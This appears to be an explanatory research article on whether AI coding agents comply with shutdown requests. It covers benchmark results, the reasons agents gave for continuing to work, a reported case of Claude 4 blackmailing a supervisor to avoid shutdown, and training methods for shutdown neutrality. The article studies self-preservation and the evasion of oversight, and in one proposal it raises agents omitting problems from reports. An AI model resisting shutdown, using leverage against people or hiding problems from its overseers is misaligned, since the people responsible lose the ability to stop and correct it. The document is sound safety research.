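Signatures didn't completely solve the problem. In the main runs, 61% of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat came after the model had confirmed from the signature that the request was genuine. The figure was 25% on SWE-bench and 11% on Terminal-Bench.

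Testing a model with only one wording can also be misleading. Biyani and colleagues gave 19 models only the "stop now" request on SWE-bench, without signatures, and 15 of the models failed to stop in 10% of cases or fewer. Kimi K3 failed in 4%. But in the runs with all six wordings, Kimi K3 failed to stop in 46% of cases on the same benchmark when it received the budget warning.

### "Task comes first" and "nearly finished"

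A separate AI model read the non-compliant responses in the main runs and assigned each one a reason:

| Stated reason | SWE-bench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task comes first | 12.0% | 22.0% | 25.8% |
| The work is nearly finished | 14.4% | 5.4% | 8.0% |
| The request looks suspicious | 7.8% | 38.6% | 20.7% |
| Agrees to stop, but chooses "postpone" | 1.8% | 0.0% | 18.5% |
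| No reason given | 52.1% | 23.9% | 9.1% |
| Other reasons | 12.0% | 10.1% | 17.8% |

The first two reasons are closest to those a one-episode agent would have. Together they account for between a quarter and a third of non-compliant responses, or about 0.2% of all tests on SWE-bench, 1% on Terminal-Bench and 0.4% on SWE-chat. In one case, Kimi confirmed that a scheduled shutdown was genuine but postponed the shutdown because it had finished its fix but not yet submitted it. In another, it took the budget warning as a reason to apply its fix before the budget ran out.

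Other cases look like mistakes. In almost half of the non-compliant responses to "stop now" on SWE-chat, the model agreed to stop without asking for more time, but chose the command for postponing. On SWE-bench, in more than half of the non-compliant responses, the model gave no reason and just kept working. Watching only for open refusals would miss most of the non-compliance on both benchmarks.

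A model's stated reason doesn't prove its motive. A model that writes "the task comes first" may want the reward for finishing, think its user would want the work finished, or be repeating a phrase that often accompanies unfinished work. Biyani and colleagues don't claim that their labels show what caused the behaviour.

### Early and late requests

An agent that gets a single reward at the end loses the most by being stopped when the job is almost done. Coding benchmarks usually score only the finished work, so a model optimizing for that score should resist shutdown more as it nears the end.

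On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% in the first tenth of the record to 1.2% in the last. The rise was uneven, and the rate was just as high slightly before the middle. DeepSeek accounted for much of the rise, with its rate going from 1.6% to 6.1%. The responses that gave "nearly finished" as their reason all came after the first four tenths, and most came in the last three.

On Terminal-Bench, the non-compliance rate was 4.0% for requests in the first tenth of an episode, peaked at 4.5% just after the middle and fell to 1.9% in the last tenth. Much of the early non-compliance came from Qwen, whose responses often treated early requests as fake. Excluding responses that called the request suspicious leaves about 1.1% in the first tenth, 3.5% just after the middle and 1.6% in the last tenth. Doubts about the request therefore explain the high starting rate, but not the later fall.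 On SWE-chat, the overall rate hardly changed with the request's position.

The results from runs without signatures weakly support the prediction. Between the first and last tenths, failures to stop rose from 2.3% to 10.0% on SWE-bench and from 14.8% to 22.9% on Terminal-Bench. But each tenth contained only about 200 responses across all seven models, and the rates in between went up and down.

These results are weak evidence that resistance grows as a task nears its end. The researchers measured position by counting messages, so an agent at the halfway point may not have used half the time or done half the work. It might fix a bug early and spend the remaining messages on tests. On SWE-chat, every model received the same records, so a model was often asked to abandon work that another model had done.

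Late requests may also look more realistic. When two other AI models rated how likely each SWE-chat record was to be a test, their average score fell from 0.85 for early requests to 0.74 for late ones. If the tested models also found late requests more realistic, some might have behaved differently late in a session because they were less suspicious of a test, regardless of how much they had left to lose.

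### Preventing the request

ShutdownMod measures only what a model does after a shutdown request arrives. An agent that persuaded its owner never to send one would count as compliant. Thorstad describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 4 read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The scenario was artificial, but the experiment shows that a model can try to prevent a shutdown before anyone asks it to stop.

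The models in ShutdownMod usually gave only one reply, or two if they checked the signature, and the software blocked any task commands. They therefore couldn't spend several days preparing for an interruption, as the shop agent could. All three sets of records also come from software work, so they don't show how an agent would respond if its owner interrupted a negotiation with a supplier.

### Training agents not to mind

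Ordinary training can teach simple agents to resist shutdown. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2017 experiment by Leike and colleagues in a small grid world. An agent trained with A2C, a policy-gradient method, learned to resist shutdown, while one trained with Rainbow, a form of Q-learning, allowed it. Both results agree with the theory of safe interruptibility.

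Thornley and colleagues tested an alternative, which was to train agents to have no preference about how long they run. In their main example, a run lasts four steps unless the agent presses a button that adds four more. The best coin it can reach is worth 2 points in a short run and 3 in a long one. Agents with ordinary training almost always pressed the button and scored 0.20 for neutrality. Agents trained to be neutral pressed it about half the time and scored 0.99. The neutral agents collected 90% of the coins available in the run length they chose, compared with 94% for the ordinary agents. This measure again leaves out the coins an agent misses by choosing a short run.

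The method works best when short and long runs offer similar rewards, so developers have to scale the rewards to match. The scaling can be rough, since neutrality stayed above 0.5 when one coin was worth anything from a tenth to ten times as much as the other. But 0.5 isn't a demanding standard, because an agent that chose the same length 89% of the time would score about that. For a week-long job, a developer would have to estimate the reward available in a run that ends on Tuesday and in one that ends on Friday.

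The real aim is an agent that won't give anything up to change when it is shut down, not just one that chooses randomly between run lengths. Cullen and colleagues tested this with two language models, Qwen and Llama, in situations unlike their training, where the models could give something up to influence when shutdown happened. Before training, the average probability that they would do so was 0.62 for Qwen and 0.42 for Llama. Training roughly halved it, to 0.30 and 0.23. Cullen and colleagues also report that the share of prompts on which giving something up was the most likely choice fell from 59% to 1% for Qwen and from 53% to 0% for Llama.

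The two measures give very different results. If a developer always made Qwen take its most likely choice, it would almost never give something up to influence its shutdown. But language models usually pick at random according to their probabilities, so Qwen would still do so in about three cases out of ten. If it had five independent chances during a week, each with a probability of 0.3, it would take at least one 83% of the time. This is well short of an agent that never does so. The test also used choices written out for the model, not a long job in which it had to find a way to resist.

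### Varying the length of training episodes

None of these experiments varied the length of the training episodes. Thornley and colleagues suspect that no shutdown timer is both long enough to keep an agent capable and short enough to be safe, but they haven't tested any timer lengths. So we don't know whether a model trained on week-long jobs resists interruption more than the same model trained on hour-long ones.

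Researchers could find out by training separate versions of one open model, such as Qwen, on simulated jobs that last an hour, a day or a week. Each version would get the same amount of training. Some would earn points every hour, and others would earn a single reward at the end of the job. The researchers would then interrupt all of them on the same new jobs, with a signed request from the owner and clear instructions that stopping takes priority.

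The jobs should separate time from progress. In one, the agent might be almost finished with three days to spare, while in another it has barely started and has three hours left. In some runs, the researchers would truthfully tell the agent that its reward is already final. Different causes of resistance would then lead to different results:

| Cause of resistance | When resistance should be most common |
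|---|---|
| Wanting points earned by the hour | When many hours of paid work remain |
| Wanting one reward at the end | When the job is nearly finished and the reward isn't final |
| A habit of finishing things | When the job is nearly finished, even if the reward is final |
| Confusion about priorities | When the instructions are unclear, whatever the reward |

If longer episodes themselves make agents harder to stop, the version trained on week-long jobs should resist shutdown more than the version trained on hour-long ones, even at the same point in the same job. The researchers should also let the agent write the owner's daily report and check whether it leaves out problems that would lead the owner to stop it.

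The experiment would have to be large because refusals are rare. Researchers would need about 4,700 independent tests of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between refusal rates of 0.5% and 1%, at the usual 5% significance level. Ten interruptions in the same simulated week wouldn't count as ten independent tests, so researchers would need thousands of different jobs or a model that refuses more often.
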